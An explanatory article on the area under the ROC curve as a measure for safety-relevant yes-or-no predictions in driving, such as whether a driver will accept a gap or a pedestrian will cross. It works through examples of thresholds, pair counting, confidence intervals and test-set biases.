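# The area under the ROC curve as a measure of safety-relevant predictions in driving

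## What does a yes-or-no prediction decide in driving, and how can it be wrong?

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is a number between 0 and 1 that summarises how well a model separates cases in which an event happens from cases in which it does not. Researchers use it to compare models that predict whether an event will happen. In driving, the event is usually something another road user may do in the next few seconds, such as pulling out of a side road or stepping off the kerb. Automated cars and driver-assistance systems use these predictions to plan their actions, and a wrong one can lead to a crash or unnecessary braking.

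### Gap acceptance at a junction

An automated car is driving along a main road towards a junction without traffic lights, and it has right of way. A driver coming the other way has stopped at the junction to turn left across the car's path. The driver can turn in front of the car or wait until it has passed. Traffic researchers call this choice gap acceptance. The gap is the distance or time separating the car from the junction, and the driver accepts it by turning or rejects it by waiting.

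Schumann, Kober and Zgonnikov (2023), in *Benchmarking Behavior Prediction Models in Gap Acceptance Scenarios*, define the outcome by who first enters the contested space, the patch of road where the two paths overlap. The driver accepts the gap by entering before the car does, and rejects it if the car enters first. The definition assumes that the car has right of way, because otherwise the traffic rules would require it to yield regardless of the driver's intention. It also covers a driver joining a roundabout or changing lanes on a motorway. In a lane change, the contested space has no fixed place, so they let it move alongside the other driver until the lane change begins.

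Whether a driver goes or waits depends a good deal on the size of the gap. According to *Fast Long-Term Multi-Scenario Prediction for Maneuver Planning at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024), older traffic models use the gap alone, predicting that drivers on a side road will probably cross if it is longer than about 6 seconds and merge if it is longer than about 4. Real drivers are less consistent. In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (2022), Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula had 16 people in a driving simulator turn left at junctions where an oncoming car appeared 90, 120 or 150 metres away and 4, 5 or 6 seconds from arriving. The drivers went first in 47% of 1,878 turns and waited in the rest. They went more often when the car was further away in distance or time, and only 11 times in roughly 200 when it was 90 metres and 4 seconds away. But some drivers seemed to judge mostly by distance and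 hardly by time, so different people could respond differently to the same gap.

The kind of vehicle approaching may also matter. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) used traffic recordings from the American robotaxi company Waymo to study drivers who changed lanes into the space ahead of another vehicle. These drivers left a median gap of 7.58 metres in front of Waymo's own car (706 cases) and 9.57 metres in front of human-driven cars (3,172 cases). Most of the difference remained when only cases with similar speeds were compared. A rule that describes how drivers treat one another may therefore be somewhat inaccurate for an automated car.

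A prediction helps the car because the right response depends on what the other driver will do. The car should slow early, while gentle braking is enough, if the driver is about to turn, and keep its speed if the driver is going to wait. Without a prediction, it could stay safe only by slowing for everyone who might turn, which is roughly how Waymo's cars once behaved. In WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), the reporter Katherine Bindley recalls that the cars would always let the other driver go at a four-way stop. Waymo has since made them "confidently assertive", and one of its product directors told Bindley that cars which are too passive can disrupt traffic. Too much caution can also be dangerous. Schumann and colleagues attribute it to uncertainty about what people will do, and point out that drivers behind an unexpectedly cautious car may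 run into it.

The prediction must also come early. Vinkestijn and You (2026) calculate in *GLANCE-LT* that a surprised driver needs 2.5 to 3.4 seconds to stop from speeds of 30 to 70 km/h, given the braking power that regulations require of new cars. They conclude that a car must predict a pedestrian's crossing two to four seconds ahead. A car can detect a pedestrian early and still identify the danger too late. In the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, which they cite, a self-driving test car detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but identified the coming collision only 1.2 seconds before.

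### From a score to a decision

A prediction model usually gives each case a score rather than a plain yes or no, with a higher score when it rates the event as more likely. In the junction scene, the event is that the other driver takes the gap. A case is a positive if the event happens and a negative if it does not, so the positives here are the dangerous cases. Scores often run from 0 to 1 and look like probabilities, but they may not be reliable ones. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti, 2026) explains that scores can be read as probabilities only if they match how often the event happens, for example if it happens in about 80% of the cases the model rates at 80%.

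To turn the score into an action, the system needs a threshold above which it acts as if the event will happen. *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Yielding* (2023), a US patent application, describes how this works for pedestrians. A model scores how likely a pedestrian is to enter the road within a few seconds. If the score satisfies the threshold and the pedestrian's predicted path leads in front of the car, the car can brake. If the path leads behind the car, it may not have to do anything. Mneimneh, Dorsey and Yan's *Pedestrian intent yielding* (2024), a patent that Waymo holds, also makes the car's yielding depend on a predicted likelihood of crossing. A car can respond by degrees, for example by easing off the accelerator at a score of 0.3 and braking at 0.7, but then each step has its own threshold.

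Several other predictions in driving are also yes-or-no, such as whether a pedestrian will cross, whether a car on the motorway will change lanes, or whether a crash will happen on a stretch of road in the next few minutes. Some of these have more than two possible outcomes, which have to be reduced to two. A lane change can go left or right, but *Multi-Scenario Highway Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (2025) notes that most existing work predicts only whether the driver will change lanes. Kılınç and colleagues use a model that predicts left and right changes separately, and they add the two probabilities when they want a single score for "change".

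### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

Suppose an automated car meets 100 gaps. The other driver takes the gap in 20 cases and waits in 80. The car's software scores every gap and uses a threshold of 0.5 to turn each score into a yes-or-no prediction. Prediction and event can combine in four ways, shown here with invented counts.

| | Other driver takes the gap (20 positives) | Other driver waits (80 negatives) |
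|---|---|---|
| Score above the threshold: the car slows | True positive: 16 | False alarm (false positive): 8 |
| Score not above the threshold: the car keeps its speed | Miss (false negative): 4 | True negative: 72 |

Five rates follow from these counts:

- The share of positives is the fraction of all cases that are positive, here 20 of 100, or 20%. Other names for it are prevalence and base rate.
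- The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of positives that the system catches: 16 of 20, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of negatives that the system wrongly flags: 8 of 80, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. The system raised 24 alarms and 16 were right, which makes 67%.
- Accuracy is the fraction of all cases that the system classifies correctly: 16 plus 72, or 88 of 100.

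The true positive rate uses only the left-hand column of the table, and the false positive rate uses only the right-hand one. Precision and accuracy use both columns, so they also depend on the share of positives in the data. That share varies a great deal, from 47% in the simulator study of left turns to 27% in the Toronto street recordings that Vinkestijn and You use, where the positives are pedestrians who go on to cross and the figure is for test cases four seconds ahead. Han, Abdel-Aty and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time Secondary Crash Likelihood Prediction Excluding Post Primary Crash Features*, study crashes in the disturbed traffic behind an earlier crash, and these made up about 2.5% of all crashes on the Florida freeways they examined.

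Accuracy is the most familiar of the five rates and the easiest to misinterpret. A system that never predicted a turn would be right about all 80 waiting drivers, giving it 80% accuracy, but it would miss every driver who pulled out. When Vinkestijn and You retrained ViCross, an existing pedestrian model, and tested it on recordings from a second collection, it almost never predicted a crossing. Its accuracy when predicting four seconds ahead was still 0.70, the highest of any model in that comparison, because the pedestrian did not cross in 66% of the cases.

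Even without such a degenerate model, accuracy doesn't show which kind of error a predictor makes. *NightSteps* (2026) reports how well licensed drivers could tell from night-time footage whether a pedestrian would cross. Over 115 potential crossings in six cities, their average accuracy was 88%, with a recall of 86% and a precision of 76%. Accuracy was 92% on the clips from New York and 89% on those from Madrid. In New York the viewers caught every pedestrian who crossed, so all their mistakes were false alarms, whereas in Madrid they missed 28% of the crossers. Twenty clips per city are too few to conclude much about New York or Madrid, but the results show how differently two people with nearly equal accuracy might drive.

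### Moving the threshold

Whoever builds the system can change the threshold without changing the model. Here are the same 100 gaps and scores at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Misses (of 20) | False alarms (of 80) | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | 2 | 50% | 2.5% | 83% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 8 | 80% | 10% | 67% | 88% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 24 | 95% | 30% | 44% | 75% |

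Lowering the threshold can only add alarms. Each new alarm either prevents a miss or is false, so as the threshold falls, misses never increase and false alarms never decrease. At the lowest threshold the car slows for all 100 drivers and misses none, and at the highest it slows for nobody and misses all 20. Reducing both errors at once requires a model that more consistently gives higher scores to the drivers who go than to those who wait.

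The first two rows have the same accuracy because each contains 12 errors. But at a threshold of 0.8, the car does not slow down for ten drivers who turn across its path, compared with four at 0.5. Schumann and colleagues criticize accuracy in general for not distinguishing misses from false alarms, which they say matters most when the car has almost no time left to brake safely.

Researchers set the threshold in different ways. *MTF-Net* (2026), which presents a model of pedestrian intention, counts a score above 0.5 as a crossing. Vinkestijn and You tune the threshold separately for each model, choosing the one with the best F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) on half of the test cases and measuring performance on the other half. For comparison, Kılınç and colleagues include a simple rule that predicts a lane change whenever a car's sideways speed reaches a threshold. They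 choose the threshold with the best balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight regardless of its size, on the training data.

Some models are cautious and readily flag potential crossings. On the harder of its two data sets, the model in *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion* (2026) flags 81% of the pedestrians who cross and about 39% of those who do not, with a precision of 76%. The paper describes this readiness to flag crossings as a common trade-off in the field.

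Models are hard to compare when each result consists of two rates. A true positive rate of 80% with a false positive rate of 10% is not clearly better or worse than 95% with 30%, and in the table above both results come from the same model. One result is clearly better only if it is better on both rates, or better on one and equal on the other. Published results seldom meet either condition, but Han and colleagues could compare their crash model with an earlier one at the same false positive rate of 20%, where theirs caught 91% of secondary crashes and the earlier one caught 66%.

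Researchers would therefore like a single number for each model that does not require choosing a threshold first. Many use AUC. *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (2026) uses it as the main measure for ranking models because accuracy, unlike AUC, changes with the proportion of pedestrians who cross. *MTF-Net* uses it to decide when to stop training. For a car, the number should also reflect the effects of errors on the road. At a threshold of 0.5, the car in the example slows for eight drivers who were going to wait anyway and does not slow for four who turn in front of it. Does a model's AUC reflect the difference between these two mistakes?

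## What does the area under the ROC curve measure?

The answer depends on what goes into an AUC, which is easiest to see by working one out by hand. Take ten gaps at the junction. The other driver took the gap in five cases and refused it in five. Two invented models, P and Q, score all ten. Listed from the highest score to the lowest, with 1 for a gap that the driver took and 0 for one that the driver refused, the gaps come out in these orders:

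- Model P: 1111000001
- Model Q: 1011011000

Model P gives its four highest scores to drivers who went, but its lowest score to the fifth driver who went. Model Q gives its second-highest score to a driver who waited, but its seven highest scores include those of all five drivers who went.

### From a ranked list to a curve

A threshold divides the list in two, and the car slows for every gap above it. With ten different scores, there are only eleven places to put the threshold, from above the first gap to below the last. For each place, the table gives the true positive rate (TPR), the false positive rate (FPR) and the Youden index (TPR − FPR).

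| Gaps above the cut | P: TPR | P: FPR | P: Youden index | Q: TPR | Q: FPR | Q: Youden index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
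| 8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 1 | −0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots these pairs of rates, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. The name comes from radar engineering. Every curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the car slows for nobody, and ends in the top right. Moving the cut down past one more gap adds one step to the curve. The step goes up if the driver took the gap, which adds a true positive, and to the right if the driver waited, which adds a false positive. With five positives and five negatives, each step is a fifth of the plot's height or width.

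Model P's curve rises four steps along the left edge to a true positive rate of 0.8, runs level across the whole plot, and rises its last step along the right edge. Model Q's curve goes one step up, one right, two up, one right and two up, reaching the top of the plot at a false positive rate of 0.4. It then follows the top edge to the right corner. The curves cross at a false positive rate of 0.4, with P's higher to the left of that point and Q's higher to the right.

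More cases make the steps finer. For the 100 gaps of the earlier example, the thresholds of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 give the points (0.025, 0.5), (0.1, 0.8) and (0.3, 0.95) on a single curve. Joining these points to each other and to the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1) with straight lines gives an area of about 0.91. Bradley (1997), in *The Use of the Area Under the ROC Curve*, warns that this method systematically underestimates the area because the full curve bulges above the lines, but the error is small with enough points.

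### Counting pairs

The area under Model P's curve is 0.80, because the curve is 0.8 high across the full width of the plot. The area under Model Q's curve consists of five columns, each 0.2 wide, with heights of 0.2, 0.6, 1, 1 and 1. Their areas add up to 0.76.

Counting pairs of drivers gives the same two numbers without a plot. Pairing each of the five drivers who went with each of the five who waited makes 25 pairs, and each model's number is the fraction of those pairs in which the driver who went has the higher score. In Model P's list, the first four positives each outscore all five negatives and the last positive outscores none, so 20 of the 25 pairs are in the right order, or 0.80. In Model Q's list, the negative in second place has one positive above it, the negative in fifth place has three, and the last three negatives have five each, so 19 of the 25 pairs are in the right order,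 or 0.76.

The two methods must agree, which can be seen by dividing the plot into 25 cells, with one column for each negative and one row for each positive, both in the order of the list. When the curve crosses a negative's column, its height in steps is the number of positives earlier in the list, which are the positives that outscore that negative. So the cells under the curve are those whose positive outscores their negative. Each cell has an area of 1/25, so the area under the curve equals the share of pairs in the right order. The argument works for any number of positives and negatives.

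Ties count as half. Suppose Model Q gave the same score to the gaps in second and third place, a negative and a positive. No threshold could then separate them, and the curve would move up and right at once, along the diagonal of one cell. Half of that cell would lie under the curve, so the count would rise from 19 to 19.5 and the AUC to 0.78. In symbols, with S₁ for the score of a random positive and S₀ for that of a random negative,

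AUC = P(S₁ > S₀) + ½ P(S₁ = S₀).

The Mann-Whitney test, a form of the Wilcoxon test, uses the same count. It compares every member of one group with every member of another to check whether values in the first group tend to be higher. Bamber (1975), in *The area above the ordinal dominance graph*, connected this statistic with the area under the ROC curve. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained the connection to radiologists using 109 brain scans, 51 of them abnormal, which one reader had rated from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal). Of the 2,958 pairs of one abnormal and one normal scan, the reader rated the abnormal scan higher in 2,487 and gave both scans the same rating in 310. Counting each tie as half gives 0.893, which equals the area under the ROC curve when straight lines join its points.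 This equality requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed, so it also holds for scores from a neural network.

### AUC as an average

Because the plot is one unit wide, the area under the curve equals the curve's average height. AUC is therefore the average true positive rate when every false positive rate from 0 to 1 counts equally. *Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) gives this interpretation in the medical terms sensitivity and specificity. At any false positive rate below 100%, model P catches 80% of the drivers who go, so its average is 80%. Model Q catches 20% of them over the first fifth of the false positive range, 60% over the second fifth and 100% over the rest, for an average of 76%. A false positive rate of 90%, at which the car would slow for almost every waiting driver, counts as much toward this average as a rate of 10%.

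Baranovski (2026), in *One Curve, Different Weights*, writes AUC as one half plus an average of the Youden index. The index is zero for a system that slows at random, since such a system would slow for the same share of both groups, so it measures how much better than chance the model does at one cut. If Jₖ is the index when the car slows for the top k of n gaps, and no two scores are equal, then

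AUC = ½ + (J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₙ₋₁) / n.

In the table, the indices add up to 3.0 for Model P and 2.6 for Model Q. Dividing each sum by ten and adding one half gives 0.80 and 0.76 again. This average gives equal weight to slowing for the top 10%, the top 50% and the top 90% of gaps.

The formula follows from the positions of the gaps in the list. A gap in position r is above the cut for 10 − r of the nine cuts, so the sum of the indices equals the average position of the negatives minus the average position of the positives. In a perfect list, the drivers who went would be in positions 1 to 5 and those who waited in positions 6 to 10. The averages would be 3 and 8, a difference of five, which gives an AUC of 1. Each pair in the wrong order moves one positive down a position and one negative up a position. This brings the averages 0.4 positions closer and lowers AUC by 0.04, which is one pair in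 25. Model P has five such pairs, so its averages are 3.0 positions apart, and Model Q has six, so its averages are 2.6 apart.

### What the values mean

An AUC of 1.0 means that every positive outscores every negative. The curve runs up the left-hand edge and along the top, and at least one threshold avoids both misses and false alarms. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and their curve stays close to the diagonal. A model that gives every gap the same score also gets 0.5, because all its pairs are ties. Hand points out that if a model's AUC is below 0.5, reversing its predictions raises it above 0.5, so 0.3 becomes 0.7. Some researchers prefer a scale that starts at zero and report the Gini coefficient, which is twice the AUC minus one. It is 0.60 for Model P and 0.52 for Model Q.

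In practice, an AUC of 1.0 may be impossible for any model. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, study the highest AUC that a perfect predictor could achieve, which is below 1 when the same inputs can lead to different outcomes. The simulator study of left turns found that drivers vary in this way. Suppose large and small gaps are equally common, and drivers take 80% of the large ones and 20% of the small ones. The best a model can do is to score large gaps higher than small ones. If we pick one driver who went and one who waited, there is a 0.8 probability that the first faced a large gap and the same probability that the second faced a small one. So 64% of pairs are in the right order, 32% are ties and 4% are in the wrong order. Ties count as half, so the AUC is 0.64 + 0.16, or 0.80. If the model can observe only gap size, more training can't raise the AUC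 above this. A model that can also see the other car starting to creep forward might do better.

An AUC is hard to judge without knowing how predictable the event is. A value of 0.80 could be the best achievable on one data set and a poor result on another.

### Only the order of the scores counts

Every calculation so far has used only the order of the gaps. Halving all of Model P's scores would leave its AUC at 0.80, and so would any other change that kept the gaps in the same order. AUC therefore doesn't measure calibration, which is whether the scores are correct as probabilities.

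An extreme example is a model that gives a score of 0.99 to each of the five drivers who go and 0.98 to each of the five who wait. Its AUC is 1.0, although it rates every waiting driver as almost certain to pull out. With a threshold of 0.5, the car would slow for all ten. The Brier score reflects this error because it is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for going, 0 for waiting), so lower is better. This model's Brier score is 0.48. A model that gave every driver a score of 0.5 would have a better Brier score, 0.25, but an AUC of only 0.5.

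Which model is more useful depends on how the car uses the score. With a record of past outcomes, an engineer can set the first model's threshold at 0.985, and the car will make no errors on these ten gaps. No threshold achieves this for the second model. But a planner that treats the scores as probabilities, for instance to weigh collision risk against the delay from braking, would make serious mistakes with the first model, and nobody could tell this from its AUC.

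### From radar to machine learning

The name "ROC curve" seems to appear first in reports that Peterson, Birdsall and Fox wrote in 1953. They were studying a receiver that has to classify a varying voltage as noise alone or as a signal plus noise. Their axes were the probabilities of a false alarm and of a hit, and their "operating level" is now called a threshold. Many accounts trace the curve further back, to radar operators in the Second World War, but Huijzer.xyz's *The history of the ROC curve* (2024) follows the citations and finds no evidence for this. British operators judged their displays by eye, and similar plots from the early 1950s had different axes.

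According to Acoustics Today (2021), Peterson and Birdsall belonged to the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan, where their colleague Spike Tanner applied the theory to human perception. David Green and John Swets extended it into a general account of how people detect faint stimuli, especially sounds. In a forced-choice experiment, a listener hears one recording of noise alone and one of a signal in noise, and has to pick the one with the signal. Green and Swets showed that the probability of picking correctly equals the area under the listener's ROC curve. This is another form of the pair count, in which the experimenter presents the pairs directly.

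Medicine adopted the method in the 1960s, largely through the work of Lee Lusted. Radiologists face the same trade-off between misses and false alarms as designers of driving systems. Metz (1979), in *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation*, argued for the curve on the grounds that accuracy and a single pair of sensitivity and specificity values are both limited measures of diagnostic performance.

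Bradley compared six machine learning algorithms on six medical datasets, including diabetes and heart disease records, and scored them by both accuracy and AUC. Statistical tests detected differences between the algorithms better with AUC than with accuracy. Partly for that reason, Bradley recommended AUC over accuracy when researchers want a single number to measure an algorithm's performance.

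### How far off a measured AUC can be

Researchers calculate AUC from a sample of cases, and another sample would give a somewhat different value. The 25 pairs in the example make the sample look bigger than it is, because they come from only ten drivers, each of whom appears in five pairs. All five pairs that Model P orders wrongly include the same driver, the one at the bottom of the list. Without that driver in the test set, the model's AUC would have been 1.0.

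Hanley and McNeil give a formula for the standard error, the typical size of this sampling error, that allows for the overlap between pairs. For an AUC of A, measured on m positives and n negatives, it is

SE = √{ [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn) }.

Q₁ is the probability that two random positives both outscore the same negative, and Q₂ is the probability that one random positive outscores two negatives. If these are unknown, Hanley and McNeil approximate Q₁ by A/(2 − A) and Q₂ by 2A²/(1 + A).

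For Model P, with an AUC of 0.80 on five positives and five negatives, the standard error is 0.148. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.51 to 1.09. The upper end is impossible because an AUC cannot exceed 1, so the symmetric interval is unreliable in small samples. Hanley and McNeil found that sample values are skewed towards 0.5, more strongly as the true AUC approaches 1, and they recommend an exact, asymmetric interval in such cases. But even this rough calculation shows that with ten gaps we can hardly distinguish Model P from a model that guesses.

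The same formula shows what happens in larger test sets when positives are rare. All three rows assume an AUC of 0.80.

| Positives | Negatives | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 0.014 | 0.773 to 0.827 |
| 50 | 950 | 0.038 | 0.725 to 0.875 |
| 50 | 9,950 | 0.038 | 0.726 to 0.874 |

The interval is almost three times as wide when only 50 of the 1,000 cases are positive. Adding 9,000 more negatives barely narrows it. With them, we can estimate more precisely where each of the 50 positives ranks among the negatives, but 50 drivers are still a small sample of all the drivers who might pull out. Collecting 50 positives takes 2,000 cases if 2.5% of cases are positive, which is the share of secondary crashes among the crashes on the Florida freeways.

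Intervals are often wide even when positives are not so rare. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) reports that, in a median scenario, the confidence interval for AUC was wider than 0.05 with 1,000 cases. In the first row of the table, where positives and negatives are equal in number, the interval is about 0.055 wide.

Large test sets are therefore needed to detect small differences between models. Hanley and McNeil calculate that a study needs 176 positives and 176 negatives per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true AUCs of 0.825 and 0.90, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. Distinguishing Model Q's AUC of 0.76 from Model P's 0.80 would take about 860 of each by the same method. These figures apply when each model has its own test cases. If both models score the same cases, as they do in most driving studies, a paired test can detect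 the difference with fewer cases, because an unpredictable driver tends to lower both AUCs.

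## Which biases in a test set does AUC resist, and which does it not?

A test set is biased when its cases differ systematically from those a car will meet on the road. Collecting more cases in the same way reduces sampling error but does not correct this bias. AUC resists one bias, a wrong share of positives, but does not protect against the wrong kind of positives or negatives. Schumann and colleagues credit AUC with overcoming a central criticism of accuracy, its sensitivity to biases in the test set, but this is correct only for the first bias.

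### When only the share of positives changes

Li (2024), in *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation*, writes accuracy as a weighted average of two rates:

accuracy = (share of positives × true positive rate) + (share of negatives × true negative rate).

The true negative rate is one minus the false positive rate. For the 100 gaps at a threshold of 0.5, the formula gives an accuracy of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.88. If the same car met equal numbers of drivers who go and drivers who wait, its accuracy would fall to 0.85, even though it would predict each group as accurately as before.

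Such a change can even reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose each model uses the cutoff that gives its highest Youden index, so that Model P slows for its top four gaps and Model Q for its top seven. Model P then slows for 80% of the drivers who go and none of those who wait, while Model Q slows for all of the drivers who go and 40% of those who wait.

| Share of positives | Accuracy of P | Accuracy of Q | AUC of P | AUC of Q |
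|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98% | 64% | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 90% | 80% | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 90% | 82% | 96% | 0.80 | 0.76 |

The AUC columns stay constant because AUC compares one random positive with one random negative, so the number of each in the test set doesn't affect it. If we replace each of the five waiting drivers with nine identical ones, the 25 pairs become 225. Model P orders 180 of them correctly, so its AUC is still 0.80.

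Adding cases to a test set leaves AUC the same on average, as long as they come at random from the same population. A researcher with few positives can therefore discard most of the negatives at random without biasing AUC, although accuracy and precision would both change.

### Two versions of the same lane-change data

Schumann and colleagues tested six models on highD, which contains drone recordings from German motorways. The positives are drivers who move into the faster lane ahead of an approaching car. The full set has 1,406 accepted gaps and 7,026 rejected ones. Every driver who stayed in lane counts as having rejected a gap, although nobody knows whether these drivers wanted to change lanes.

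For this reason, the researchers also made a restricted set. It keeps all the accepted gaps but only the 1,001 rejected ones in which the driver seems to have considered a lane change. These drivers either changed lanes after the car had passed or braked behind a slower vehicle instead of moving over.

A rule that always predicts "rejected" is right in 83% of the cases in the full set and 42% of those in the restricted set. Its AUC is 0.5 on both, as it is for any rule that gives every case the same score.

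Schumann and colleagues expected the models to do better on the restricted set, which leaves out many large gaps that drivers had unintuitively rejected. AUC was better on that set, but accuracy and average displacement error, which measures how far predicted positions are from the true ones, were better on the full set. The researchers attribute the higher accuracy to the large majority of rejected gaps, which the models could exploit, and cite a high miss rate as support. They conclude that AUC is the most reliable of the three measures here and rely mainly on it in the rest of their analysis.

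The criticism of accuracy is convincing whichever set is easier. The best constant prediction is right 83% of the time on the full set but only 58% of the time on the restricted one, where it always predicts "accepted". A model can therefore score 25 percentage points higher on the full set than on the restricted one without having learned anything about drivers.

The argument for AUC is weaker because it assumes that the restricted set is easier, when it could be harder. Many drivers in the full set may have had no slower vehicle ahead and no reason to change lanes, and these may be the easiest cases for a model that takes the traffic ahead into account. If so, only accuracy and displacement error correctly indicated which set was easier. The benchmark has no separate measure of difficulty to settle this. It also trains each model anew on each set, so a difference in AUC may come from the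 training data as well as the test data.

The comparison also does not test whether AUC resists a change in the share of positives. To test that, the researchers would have had to remove 6,025 rejected gaps at random and test the same trained models again. Instead, they removed a particular kind of driver, which would be expected to change AUC.

### A proof that AUC is "better" than accuracy

Schumann and colleagues cite Huang and Ling (2005), in *Using AUC and accuracy in evaluating learning algorithms*, as further support. Huang and Ling argue, from theory and experiments, that AUC is a better measure than accuracy in a precisely defined sense. An earlier conference paper by Ling, Huang and Zhang (2003), *AUC*, sets out two criteria for comparing the measures, which apply to pairs of ranked lists like those of Models P and Q:

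- The degree of consistency concerns pairs of lists that differ on both measures. It is the fraction of these pairs in which the list with the higher AUC also has the higher accuracy.
- The degree of discriminancy is a ratio. It divides the number of pairs with different AUCs but equal accuracy by the number with different accuracies but equal AUC.

AUC counts as better if its consistency with accuracy is above 0.5 and its discriminancy is above 1.

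Ling and colleagues checked both criteria on every possible list for small test sets. Five positives and five negatives can form 252 lists, including those of Models P and Q. To calculate accuracy, they treated the top half of each list as predicted positives. Model P then classifies eight cases correctly and Model Q six. Model P also has the higher AUC, so the two measures agree on this pair. They disagree on Model P and the list 1110011000, which has a higher AUC than Model P (0.84) but a lower accuracy (60%). Among pairs that differ on both measures, the measures agree on 19,742 and disagree on 766, a consistency of 96%. AUC differs in 9,416 pairs that have equal accuracy, while accuracy differs in 618 pairs that have equal AUC, a ratio of about 15. With 16 cases, consistency is 93.5% and the ratio is almost 19.

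AUC distinguishes more pairs of classifiers than accuracy does, partly because it can take more values. With ten cases, accuracy has at most 11 possible values, while AUC has 26 when the classes are equal in size. The finer scale can change conclusions about real algorithms. Machine learning researchers had long regarded naive Bayes and decision trees, two standard classification methods, as about equally accurate, but Huang and Ling found that naive Bayes had a significantly higher AUC.

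This is a good reason to prefer AUC when comparing models on one test set, but it does little to support the conclusion about highD. The consistency criterion counts agreement with accuracy in AUC's favor, so it cannot show which measure is right when the two disagree, as they did on the lane changes. Every list in the enumeration also has the same number of positives. The 2003 proof covers only test sets with equal numbers of positives and negatives and a cutoff in the middle of the ranked list, and Ling and colleagues leave unequal classes to future work.

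Some later studies claimed that choosing a model by AUC leads to better accuracy than choosing it by accuracy. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2008) point out a flaw in the experiments behind these claims.

### A simulation that varies the share of positives

Li tested the effect of the share of positives directly, using records of 6,214 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. The task was to predict who would reoffend. In the original data, 45% did. Li repeatedly replaced 30 random positives with 30 random negatives until the share of positives fell to 8%. Starting again from the original data, Li then replaced negatives with positives until the share rose to 83%. This produced 156 data sets of equal size. Because Li chose the people at random, the relationships between their characteristics and reoffending stayed largely the same.

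Li trained five kinds of model on each data set and evaluated them with 18 measures. The random forest's AUC stayed between 0.70 and 0.79 across the data sets. Accuracy was lowest when the classes were about equal in size and higher towards both extremes. Even random guessing in proportion to the share of positives produced this pattern in accuracy.

The order of the models also changed least under AUC. Li ranked the models on every data set and calculated the variance of each model's rank. For all five trained models, the variance was lower under AUC than under any other measure. For gradient boosting, it was 0.27 under AUC, 0.70 under accuracy and 1.26 under the F1 score.

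A model retrained on fewer positives also gives lower scores, an effect that the accuracy formula alone does not show. Li kept the threshold at 0.5, so as the share of positives fell to 8%, the true positive rate dropped almost to zero and the true negative rate rose almost to one. The models had moved along their ROC curves towards the bottom left corner, which hardly affects AUC because it covers all thresholds.

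The evidence is limited because the original data contain 3,439 people who did not reoffend, but the most extreme data set has 5,719 negatives, so some people must appear in it more than once. Li split the data into training and test cases at random, so copies of one person could end up in both and make the test too easy. A stable ranking of the models can also be wrong, since ranking them alphabetically would give a variance of zero. Still, the simulation comes much closer than the highD comparison to changing only the share of positives, and AUC behaves as expected from the pair count.

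*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of change label shift: the share of positives changes, but the cases within each class stay as they were. The paper warns that comparing accuracy between samples with different shares of positives is generally not meaningful. AUC can be compared between samples under label shift, but it may not be comparable if the cases within a class also change.

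### Adding easy cases

Model Q has an AUC of 0.76 on ten gaps. All five negatives are hard cases, in which drivers stopped at the junction, looked at the gap and decided to wait. Suppose we add five empty parked cars and count them as negatives because they did not pull out. If Model Q scores each of them below every driver who went, they add 25 correctly ordered pairs. Its AUC rises to 0.88, with 44 of 50 pairs right, although the model has not changed and still gets the same six pairs wrong.

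If w is the fraction of negatives that are easy, then

AUC = (1 − w) × AUC on hard negatives + w × AUC on easy negatives.

In this example, the AUC is half of 0.76 plus half of 1, or 0.88. The same applies to positives. If both classes contain several kinds of case, the overall AUC is the average of the AUCs for each combination of a kind of positive and a kind of negative, weighted by that combination's share of the pairs.

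Easy negatives also make models look more alike. If Model P scores the parked cars below all its positives too, its AUC rises from 0.80 to 0.90, and its lead over Model Q shrinks from 0.04 to 0.02. But Model P gave an extremely low score to one driver who pulled out. If the parked cars score higher than that driver, only 20 of the new pairs are in the right order, and Model P's AUC stays at 0.80. Model Q is then ahead, although neither model has changed in how well it ranks drivers who are actually deciding.

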